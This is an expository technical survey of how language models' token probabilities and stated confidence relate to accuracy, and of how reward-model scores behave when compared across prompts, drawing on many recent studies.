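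Developers can change token probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, a constant T by which they divide all the logits before applying the softmax function. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the top option has a probability of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.51 at T = 2. The order of the options stays the same and the model has received no new evidence, so the answer is no more likely to be true at 0.87 than at 0.51.

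Probability also depends on wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. Suppose a model gives "computer" 0.25, "PC" 0.20 and "typewriter" 0.30, and a multiple-choice test offers only "computer" and "typewriter". The test records "typewriter" as the model's answer, although the model gives a total of 0.45 to the two wordings that mean a computer. They proposed adjusting each option's score for how likely the model is to produce that option in the same kind of task without seeing the particular question.

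*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that splitting probability among synonyms cannot change which option wins if the total probability of all strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "computer" has 0.55, "typewriter" has 0.20 and everything else has 0.25, "computer" wins even if all of that 0.25 belongs to synonyms of "typewriter". But 0.55 may still understate the probability the model gives to the answer's meaning.

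### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match accuracy, so that, for example, about 80 percent of answers scored 0.8 are correct. The most common measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

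Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has a confidence of 0.9 in five answers, of which three are right, and 0.3 in the other five, of which two are right. Its accuracy is 0.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 and 0.1. The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of these differences, 0.2.

Another measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in nine pairs and the two tie in twelve, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.6.

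If we now replace every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.3 with 0.4, the ECE falls to zero but the AUROC stays at 0.6, because the order of the answers hasn't changed. The same holds for any rule that always turns a higher score into a higher score. A change in AUROC therefore means that some answers have changed places, which no mere change of scale can do. (Temperature is not quite such a rule. It acts on the logits and not on the final score, so it can reorder answers to different questions.)

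A low ECE alone doesn't show that a confidence score is useful. If the model in the example had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.5, its ECE would be zero, since half of them are right, but the score wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues make this argument about constant predictors in general, and add that a score can be calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly miscalibrated on part of it. For instance, a model might give every answer a confidence of 0.7, but be right 90 percent of the time about famous people and 50 percent of the time about obscure ones.

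### Why predicting text can produce calibrated probabilities

The standard training loss for language models is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a passage continues with A in 60 percent of cases and with B in the rest. If the model gives A probability p and B probability 1 − p, its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero gives 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.6. Statisticians call a loss with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

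A model trained with this loss estimates how often a continuation follows the preceding text. That frequency matches the chance that an answer is right when the text following similar questions is usually correct, as in an exam paper with an answer key, but not when writers tend to repeat a misconception.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether calibration on tokens extends to the meaning of whole answers. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. To explain why this share might be calibrated, they considered a model that was 70 percent confident on some set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering the probability of its most common answers to those questions would reduce the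 training loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. They proved that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements. Whether training makes them depends on whether the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, and this part of the argument is only partly proved.

More than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics agreed with the theory. Base models, which have had only next-token training, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Models with further training were often poorly calibrated. So were base models when they reasoned step by step on mathematics, because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working it out. In this case they were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer among 50 samples was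 almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

Even perfect calibration does not make a model truthful. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must produce false statements at a certain rate about arbitrary facts that it cannot determine from its training data. For example, a calibrated model asked for an obscure person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so the date it samples is probably wrong. The low probability of that date accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, but a reader who sees only the date doesn't see the probability.

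### What preference and reward training change

Concern about overconfident networks predates chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration in modern classifiers got worse even as they made fewer errors. *Temperature scaling*, the simplest remedy, was often the most effective. It divides the logits by one constant. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that engineers choose the constant that gives the best likelihood on held-out data, and that dividing by it does not affect accuracy.

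For language models, the best-known early evidence came from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints in part. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the letters A to D were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had found similarly poor calibration in models trained on human preferences, though the same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected it on several tests. The paper warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

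Reward training has a different optimum from the earlier training, which produced calibrated probabilities. Suppose that answer A is right 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives A with probability p and B otherwise earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p on average. This is highest at p = 1, whereas a calibrated model would give A a probability of 0.6. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same incentive as a reason for models to guess when they are uncertain.

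Most developers also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, which keeps the probability of A below 1. Under the previous section's formula for this penalty, the odds of A become (0.6/0.4) × exp(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty of β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.65, while a weak one of β = 0.1 gives it 0.92. The evidence for A is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a training setting.

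Newer studies of open models trace the loss of calibration to preference training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training, which followed training on example answers, widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 0.093 on average, while accuracy barely changed. After Moon fitted a temperature to each stage, the calibration error was nearly the same before and after preference training, which suggests that this training had mostly sharpened the probabilities and that rescaling could reverse the effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the base version and the version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected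 answers.

Training that rewards models for passing automatic checks has a similar effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that such training makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. They argue that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, so their method handles the two goals separately. On mathematics and programming tests, it matched the accuracy of a standard algorithm and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

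### The same answer after different prompts

A token probability also depends on all the text before it, including instructions unrelated to whether the answer is true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) isolated this effect by holding each answer fixed and changing only the preceding text.

Kim and Kang tested five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU), for 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. They first prompted each model for its best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that the guess was correct. They recorded the guess, the stated probability and whether the guess was right. They then placed the same guess after other prompts and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

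| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Same, plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The mean score rises almost fivefold from the first row to the last, although every answer is as correct as before. The score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. This shift from underconfidence to overconfidence hardly changed the average ECE, which went from 0.309 to 0.308, because ECE does not measure the direction of the error.

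The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations. Rescaling the old scores can't raise the AUROC, so the preceding text had changed which answers scored higher than others. The score was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, but it was useful after the original prompt.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking. Competition between wordings is a plausible explanation, though Kim and Kang did not test it directly. After a bare question, a chat model may well start with a full sentence, so a one-word reply has a low probability whether it is right or wrong. An instruction to be brief removes many of the alternative wordings, so more of the remaining alternatives differ in the answer itself. In a multiple-choice version, where every prompt asked for a letter,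 changing the prompt moved the comparison of calibration errors by 0.057 or less in four of the five models.

The original prompt also has an advantage because the models produced the answers from it. Kim and Kang compared these guesses with answers from a different prompt and found that the two sets had almost the same average score after the bare question. After the original prompt, the guesses it had produced scored 0.187 higher. A low score may therefore only mean that the answer came from a different prompt.

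Recalibration in one context does not carry over to another. Kim and Kang fitted one rule for token scores after the bare question and another for scores after the original prompt, each converting the scores into chances of being correct. They measured each rule's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). In their own contexts, the bare-question rule scored 0.196 and the original-prompt rule scored 0.170. Applying either rule in the other context raised its score to about 0.32. Predicting 0.5 for every answer would have scored better, at 0.25.

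The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in the base versions of the five models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. The study covers short English answers, which the researchers graded by string matching, and it doesn't include models that reason before answering.

### Probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning changes the preceding text far more than an instruction does. Suppose a model reaches 42 in 60 percent of its attempts at a problem, and its reasoning always ends with a firm conclusion. Once the reasoning has ended in "so the result is 42", the probability of writing 42 as the final answer may be 0.99, which measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. The probability of 42 given only the question is still about 0.6, because it averages over all the chains of reasoning the model might have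 written.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes two tests of confidence in models that answer questions about images. In one, a model answered, reasoned further and answered again, with all its earlier text still in view. The first answer had a meaningful log-probability, but after one round of further reasoning the log-probability rose to nearly zero, a probability of nearly 1. In the other test, the more often the reasoning mentioned the model's eventual answer, the more confident the model became in it, even when the answer was wrong.

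*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured models' confidence in their final answer after every step of reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics solutions, confidence was usually close to its level either without any reasoning or at the end, and in most solutions a single sentence caused the jump. Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often settled on its answer after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. A probability measured late in the reasoning will therefore often be near its maximum simply because the model has already settled on its answer.

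### Confidence stated in words

The obvious alternative to using token probabilities is to ask the model how confident it is. Sometimes this is the only option, because many commercial services do not provide token probabilities. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of deciding when a model should withhold an answer. The study could test token probabilities on a Llama model but not on GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

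A model's stated confidence, such as "90 percent", is generated text and need not agree with the token probabilities of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated where such figures come from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activations just after the answer explained 38 percent. Altering these activations also changed the stated figure, which suggests that the model computes its confidence just after answering and retrieves it when prompted for it.

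Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of its answer than the answer's token probabilities do. This conclusion concerns how the model arrives at its stated confidence, not how accurate that confidence is. In the same study, the average log-probability of the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

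Kim and Kang's results show why comparisons of the two methods disagree. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, well above the token score after a bare question (0.568) but below the token score after the original prompt (0.757). Changing the context clearly reversed which method ranked answers better in eight of the 20 combinations. These figures are also the best defence of token probabilities, because they show that token probabilities can rank answers at least as well as stated confidence in the context where the model produced the answer. A developer who can check 100 of 1,000 answers needs only the ranking, and can send the 100 lowest-scoring answers to a person without treating any score as a probability.

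Stated confidence also has weaknesses. Kim and Kang inserted answers from other sources and asked the models to rate their confidence in them. On TriviaQA, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four datasets, they gave correct answers only 0.056 more than plausible wrong ones. When the models had answered a question wrongly, they rated their own answer about as highly as the correct one.

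The gap is widest on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. The models were right 16 to 29 percent of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence. On easier tasks, neither stated confidence nor token confidence was consistently better calibrated.

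They also found that the ECE of token probabilities changed by an average of 0.149 depending on whether they rescaled the probabilities of the valid answer letters to add up to 1. For example, if A and B are the valid answers, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and other tokens have the remaining 0.6, then confidence in A is 0.3 without rescaling and 0.75 with it.

Matta and colleagues checked whether confidence scores obey the rules of probability. They drew 16 answers from a Qwen model to each of 1,500 factual questions and collected its stated confidence in them. Only one of several conflicting answers can be right, so the confidence scores for them should add up to 1. The total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, so the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers at once. Using the share of samples that agree as the confidence score avoids this problem and gave a much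 better AUROC, 0.825 against 0.559 and 0.596 for the two methods that ask the model to assess its answer. But these scores violated another rule on 31 percent of the two-step questions in a separate test, where confidence was higher for the whole question than for the second step alone with the first step's answer supplied.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence if the loss is a proper scoring rule. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. If an answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model states about 67 percent. Across five sets of questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model and from 0.378 to 0.287 for a Qwen model. There is more reason to read this stated confidence as a probability than most numbers in this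 section, because the model was trained to match it to correctness, but its calibration still varied widely between sets of questions.

### Thresholds for abstaining and escalating

Errors in a confidence score lead to wrong decisions when a system compares the score with a fixed threshold. For example, Moon used a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a system that never answers scores 0.75.

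Moon showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the raw token probability of the option for "true". A rule that answered whenever this probability exceeded 0.75 scored 0.650, worse than abstaining on every question. After Moon recalibrated the rule on labelled examples from the same questions, it answered 17 percent of them, was right on 82 percent of those, and scored slightly above 0.75. But when Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, its score fell below 0.75 again. Recalibrating on PopQA and applying the rule to TriviaQA made it cautious instead.

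A threshold can also fail to carry over between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, it was right 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time at a similar probability. A cutoff of 0.95 would have been reasonable for GPT-4 but dangerous for GPT-3.5.

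Writing the threshold into the prompt does not solve the problem. In Moon's experiments, telling models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75, but within that format, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were mostly responding to the format, though a developer who saw frequent abstentions might conclude that they were applying the threshold. Wording matters in other models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt designed for GPT-4o made Gemma 3 27B abstain on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the stated threshold reached 80 percent. With a better prompt, abstention rose with the threshold. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes its thresholds as "empirical operating points, not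 literal probabilities", which is a safer way to use them.

These documented wrong decisions happened on benchmark questions, where a mistake only loses points. None of these studies reports a deployed service that harmed someone by misusing a token probability. Kim and Kang raise the possibility of such harm in systems that abstain, escalate or verify answers. Suppose a company sends a customer's question to an employee whenever the token score is below 0.5, and then instructs the model to answer briefly. In their experiments, a similar change raised the average score from well below 0.5 to above it. Many questions would then stop reaching an employee, even if the answers had not improved.

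The same could happen when one model oversees another. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that language models acting as judges are badly overconfident when developers read the verdicts from next-token probabilities, and that the order of the options affects the result. If people reviewed only the verdicts with probabilities near 0.5, they would miss the judge's confident mistakes. Reversing the order of the options would expose some of these mistakes, because a verdict that changes with the order cannot depend only on the answers.

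## Reward model scores compared across prompts

Most reward models learn to score answers by training on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers often use the scores to compare answers to different prompts, for example when they keep the highest-scoring 30 percent of a large dataset or block every answer below a threshold. These comparisons depend on a part of the score that the training loss does not determine, although that part can still contain useful information.

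### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score r and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives the second form, which is the logistic function σ of the difference between the scores. If an annotator chose A, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r_A − r_B).

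*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions that lead to this formula. Each answer has a fixed quality, each annotator misjudges it by some amount, and the annotator picks the answer that seems better. The difference between the two errors has a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. If these assumptions hold, 73 percent of annotators choose the better answer when the scores differ by one point. With a standard normal distribution, 84 percent would. In both cases the gap in scores measures how much annotators agree, so a trivial flaw that everybody notices can produce a large gap.

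Adding a constant c to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the probability or the loss, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. This constant is a *prompt offset*, and it can be different for every prompt. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 1 and 0, and two answers to another prompt score 5 and 4. Both pairs give a 73 percent preference for the first answer and a loss of 0.31. But a cutoff of 3 keeps both answers to the second prompt and neither answer to the first.

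Gradient descent does not remove the ambiguity in a prompt's average score. When the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the slope of the loss is −0.27 for the preferred answer's score and +0.27 for the other's. These slopes add up to zero, so no comparison directly pushes the prompt's average score up or down. The average still moves during training, because one network scores every prompt and an update made for one prompt affects the scores for others.

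The Bradley-Terry model has been used for longer to rank players and teams, where this problem is much smaller. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena in which 130 language models met in 1.7 million comparisons. Chains of matches link all the models, so the data leaves only one free constant, shared by all their ratings. When annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, no comparisons link different prompts, so each prompt has its own free constant. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes the same limit for ratings of model versions. It fits the ratings separately for each arena, with one rating set to zero, and ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted".

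### Uses that survive an offset

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists common uses of reward scores and how a prompt offset affects each. The table gives the main uses and adds another, comparing averages between topics.

| Use of the scores | Can a prompt offset change the result? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | No |
| Measuring accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt | No |
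| Comparing two models' average scores on identical prompts | No |
| Keeping the top 30 percent of answers to many prompts | Yes |
| Accepting every answer above one threshold | Yes |
| Comparing average scores between topics | Yes |

Reinforcement learning on the scores also still works, because a prompt offset, like the baselines in the first section, leaves the expected update unchanged. In the formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the original model, an offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels. So whatever its offsets, a reward model can train a language model well and score highly on standard benchmarks, which mostly compare answers to the same prompt. Offsets are more likely to cause problems for the harm budgets discussed earlier, which compare an average harm score with a fixed number. If the harm scores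 came only from comparisons, an offset could make a model appear to meet its budget.

Some developers apply fixed cutoffs to scores. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) describes a reward model that helps choose its own training data. At one stage, the method keeps a pair of answers if one scores above a high cutoff and the other below a low one. At another, it keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than a set amount. If the cutoffs are 3 and 1 and the required difference is 3, answers with scores of 4 and 0 pass both rules. Adding 4 to both scores makes them 8 and 4, so the pair fails the first rule but still passes the second. The method then retrains the model with a pairwise loss, which doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, even though the cutoffs depend on it.

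Filtering by score can still help. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an evaluation model, compared training data selected by reward models with random samples of the same size. Filtering greatly improved some datasets and made less difference to others, and the model's developers used these results to decide which datasets to filter.

### A score is not the probability that an answer is good

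The logistic function converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that number is the probability that people would prefer the answer to another answer to the same prompt with a score of 0. It is not the probability that the answer is good, because nothing in the training data makes a score of 0 mean mediocre or barely acceptable. In the earlier example, the better answers have scores of 1 and 5, which become 0.73 and 0.993, although the comparisons provide no evidence that one is better than the other.

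Applying the logistic function to real scores gives implausibly high probabilities that responses are good. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports the scores that Skywork Reward V2, a widely used open reward model, gave to 19,270 responses. The median was 14.56, and the middle 90 percent ran from −4.61 to 36.00. At least half of the responses would therefore have a probability above 0.999999 of being good. These would include many responses from a deliberately weak generator if its scores were near the median.

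Offsets are harmless within a prompt, except that a large offset can erase a small difference between two answers when the reward model runs in a low-precision number format. In the same set of scores, about 11.5 percent of the prompts had at least two responses with exactly equal scores, because the reward model ran in one such format, bfloat16. Neighbouring numbers in bfloat16 are less than 0.01 apart between 1 and 2, but 0.25 apart between 32 and 64.

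Interpreting score differences as probabilities is much better justified, and researchers can check those probabilities against people's choices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) did this with reward models on a benchmark that offers four answers per prompt. It converted the four scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which cancels any prompt offset, and compared them with how often the top answer was correct. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, though the two measures did not always agree. A model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still give no indication of whether all four answers are bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) concludes that scores from such models make it hard to set a reliable acceptance threshold.

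Scores from different reward models are even less comparable, since their ranges may be very different. *RewardBench 2* (2025) therefore converts each reward model's scores into ranks within each prompt before averaging them. Ranking also removes prompt offsets, along with any real difference in quality between prompts.

### Training with the right, wrong and missing averages

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol tests how well a reward model's scores compare across prompts, which standard benchmarks leave out. The reward model scores a pool of responses to many prompts and keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, usually 30 percent. The result is the average quality rating of the responses it kept, based on ratings that the reward model does not see. The protocol separately reports how often the model ranks two responses to the same prompt correctly.

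They used this protocol to test whether training on each prompt's average rating improves selection. A network that predicts ratings is usually trained to minimize the average squared error. For the responses to one prompt, this equals the variance of the errors plus the squared difference between the average score and the average rating. If two responses have ratings of 3 and 1 and the network gives them scores of 5 and 3, both errors are 2, so the variance is zero. The average score is 4 and the average rating is 2, so the squared difference is 4.

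The experiment varied only the second part. One group of models trained on the correct averages, which in the example would push the scores towards 3 and 1. A second group trained on averages shuffled between prompts. If the shuffled average were 3.5, it would push the scores towards 4.5 and 2.5. The last group's loss omitted the averages, so it would leave scores of 5 and 3 unchanged. All three losses favoured the same gap of 2. The shuffled averages are a useful control because they have the same overall distribution as the correct ones but are assigned to the wrong prompts.

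The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and each condition had five training runs. The data came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Training used 5,239 prompts with four responses each, and the test used another 1,123 prompts.

| Model size and training target | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of selected responses |
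|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct averages | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B, shuffled averages | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7B, no averages | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B, correct averages | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B, shuffled averages | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B, no averages | 0.742 | 3.202 |

Random selection would give an average rating of about 2.85, and selection by the ratings themselves would give 3.81. At both sizes, the models trained without averages were the most accurate within prompts but selected worse responses than the models trained on correct averages. The average rating of the selected responses was 0.118 points lower for the larger models and 0.095 lower for the smaller ones, and the difference had the same sign in every matched pair of runs. The accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, so this is weak evidence that better ranking within prompts makes selection worse. It is much stronger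 evidence that developers can't rely on accuracy within prompts to choose a model for filtering.

In a second experiment, which included Bradley-Terry training, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same networks on 6,667 pairs from a related dataset, HelpSteer2, and tested them on 378 HelpSteer prompts. At the larger size, the models trained on correct averages selected responses rated 3.222 on average, compared with 3.042 for the Bradley-Terry models. When the models picked the best of four responses to the same prompt, the difference shrank from 0.180 to 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from comparing prompts. But the reversal in the table did not recur, because the models trained on correct averages also ranked responses within prompts more accurately than the others at that size.

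### Subtracting the prompt average made selection worse

If offsets were pure noise, removing them should improve selection. The obvious method is to subtract an estimate of each prompt's average score, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve reference responses with two small language models, scored them, and subtracted the average of those scores from the scores of the prompt's four human-rated responses. They then selected 454 (30 percent) of the 1,512 rated responses, with and without the subtraction.

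| Reward model | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 0.50 | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 8B) | 0.50 | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.38 | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | 0.28 | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| URM | 0.31 | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| DPA | 0.23 | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

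All six models selected less helpful responses after the subtraction. The unadjusted scores selected responses rated 3.20 to 3.33, whereas random selection would give 2.83. The subtraction lowered the ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points, a large part of that improvement over random.

The models in the first three rows learned from pairs of answers, and a pairwise loss does not determine their prompt offsets. The other three learned from ratings. Yet the two Skywork models, both trained on pairs, lost more than any of the rating-trained models. Part of a score can therefore carry information that improves a decision even when the training loss does not determine that part.

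A rule that ignored the individual responses and used only each prompt's average reference score selected responses with average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, clearly better than random. For both Skywork models, this rule did better than selecting by the scores with the average subtracted.

A prompt's average score contains both an arbitrary offset and the real quality of its responses, so subtracting it removes both. Suppose the responses to an easy prompt have ratings of 4 and 3, those to a hard prompt have ratings of 2 and 1, and the scores equal the ratings. Selecting the two highest-scoring responses keeps both from the easy prompt, with an average rating of 3.5. After each prompt's average is subtracted, both pairs score 0.5 and −0.5, so the top two are now one response from each prompt, and their average rating falls to 3. On HelpSteer, subtraction likewise moved selections from the prompts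 with the best responses to those with the worst.

Shared parameters are a likely reason why pairwise training produces useful averages. A network that learns to give lower scores to factual errors when comparing two answers to one prompt will probably also give low scores to another prompt's answers if they all contain errors. How useful the averages are also depends on the prompt text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

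The result also held outside HelpSteer, with one exception. Subtraction reduced the share of responses that followed explicit instructions by 0.059 to 0.107 for all six models. On news summaries, it reduced the amount of important content for five of the six and left the result for ArmoRM almost unchanged. Subtraction also led to losses of 0.098 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.215 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, which graded HelpSteer responses by writing a number. The size of the loss depended on which models wrote the reference responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the average to subtract, the best fraction was almost always zero.

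The averages are still not trustworthy as measurements. On HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six reward models' scores. In a larger set of 17 reward models, all gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A developer who compared average scores on long and short prompts might conclude that a language model handles long ones badly. Averages can also mislead when different language models answer different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski assigned five language models to different mixes of prompts and ranked them by average score. Depending on the reward model, this ranking differed from the one based on all prompts in 0 to 12 of 20 trials.

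It is not yet known whether better selection produces better language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small model on data selected with the unadjusted scores and another on data selected after subtraction. The two datasets shared slightly less than half of their responses, and two language models acting as judges found no difference between the trained models. The judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, so the test was too weak to show that the models were equally good. The mistakes documented so far concern which responses end up in a dataset, and none involve a deployed filter or safety threshold failing because of a prompt offset.

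### Training scores to be comparable

Training on ratings is the most direct remedy, because adding a constant to correct predictions increases the squared error. The experiments with correct averages support this in small models, but the evidence from the released models is less clear. The three that learned from ratings selected HelpSteer responses with averages of 3.28 to 3.33, compared with 3.20 to 3.27 for the three that learned from pairs, but two of the rating-trained models had been trained on HelpSteer ratings. Ratings are also noisy. On a scale where 1 means no noise, estimates of the reliability of a single annotator's helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 range from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the method.

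Another approach still uses comparisons but has annotators compare answers to different prompts, which connects each prompt's otherwise separate comparisons. Sun and colleagues argue that this also makes the labels more accurate, because the differences in quality are larger. In their model, if annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt 67.5 percent of the time, and average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, accuracy rises to about 72.5 percent for answers to different prompts.

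In their experiments, reward models trained on mixed pairs were better at picking the best of 500 answers to a prompt, especially when the answers in the same-prompt pairs had been very similar. But an offset shifts all of a prompt's scores equally and cannot change which answer scores highest, so this result does not show that scores became comparable across prompts. The labels also came from another reward model, so those on mixed pairs depended on that model's own offset for each prompt. Since no people were involved, the experiments did not test whether people can reliably compare answers to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good explanation of tax law.

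Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions to chatbot answers. They used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and then dropped the neutral level. For each of the lowest three remaining levels, their network estimates the probability that the user's satisfaction exceeds that level. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. Because the loss compares each probability with a label, it penalizes adding an arbitrary offset to the scores.

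Peng and colleagues reported an expected calibration error of 2.76 percent for their reward model, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. They fitted two constants on half of the test data and then computed the error from score differences between responses to the same prompt, so it does not test comparisons across prompts. To test those, they measured how well the score separated satisfied from dissatisfied users on 948 responses to different prompts. Their model did much better than conventional reward models, but the satisfaction labels came from the same sorting procedure as its training data.

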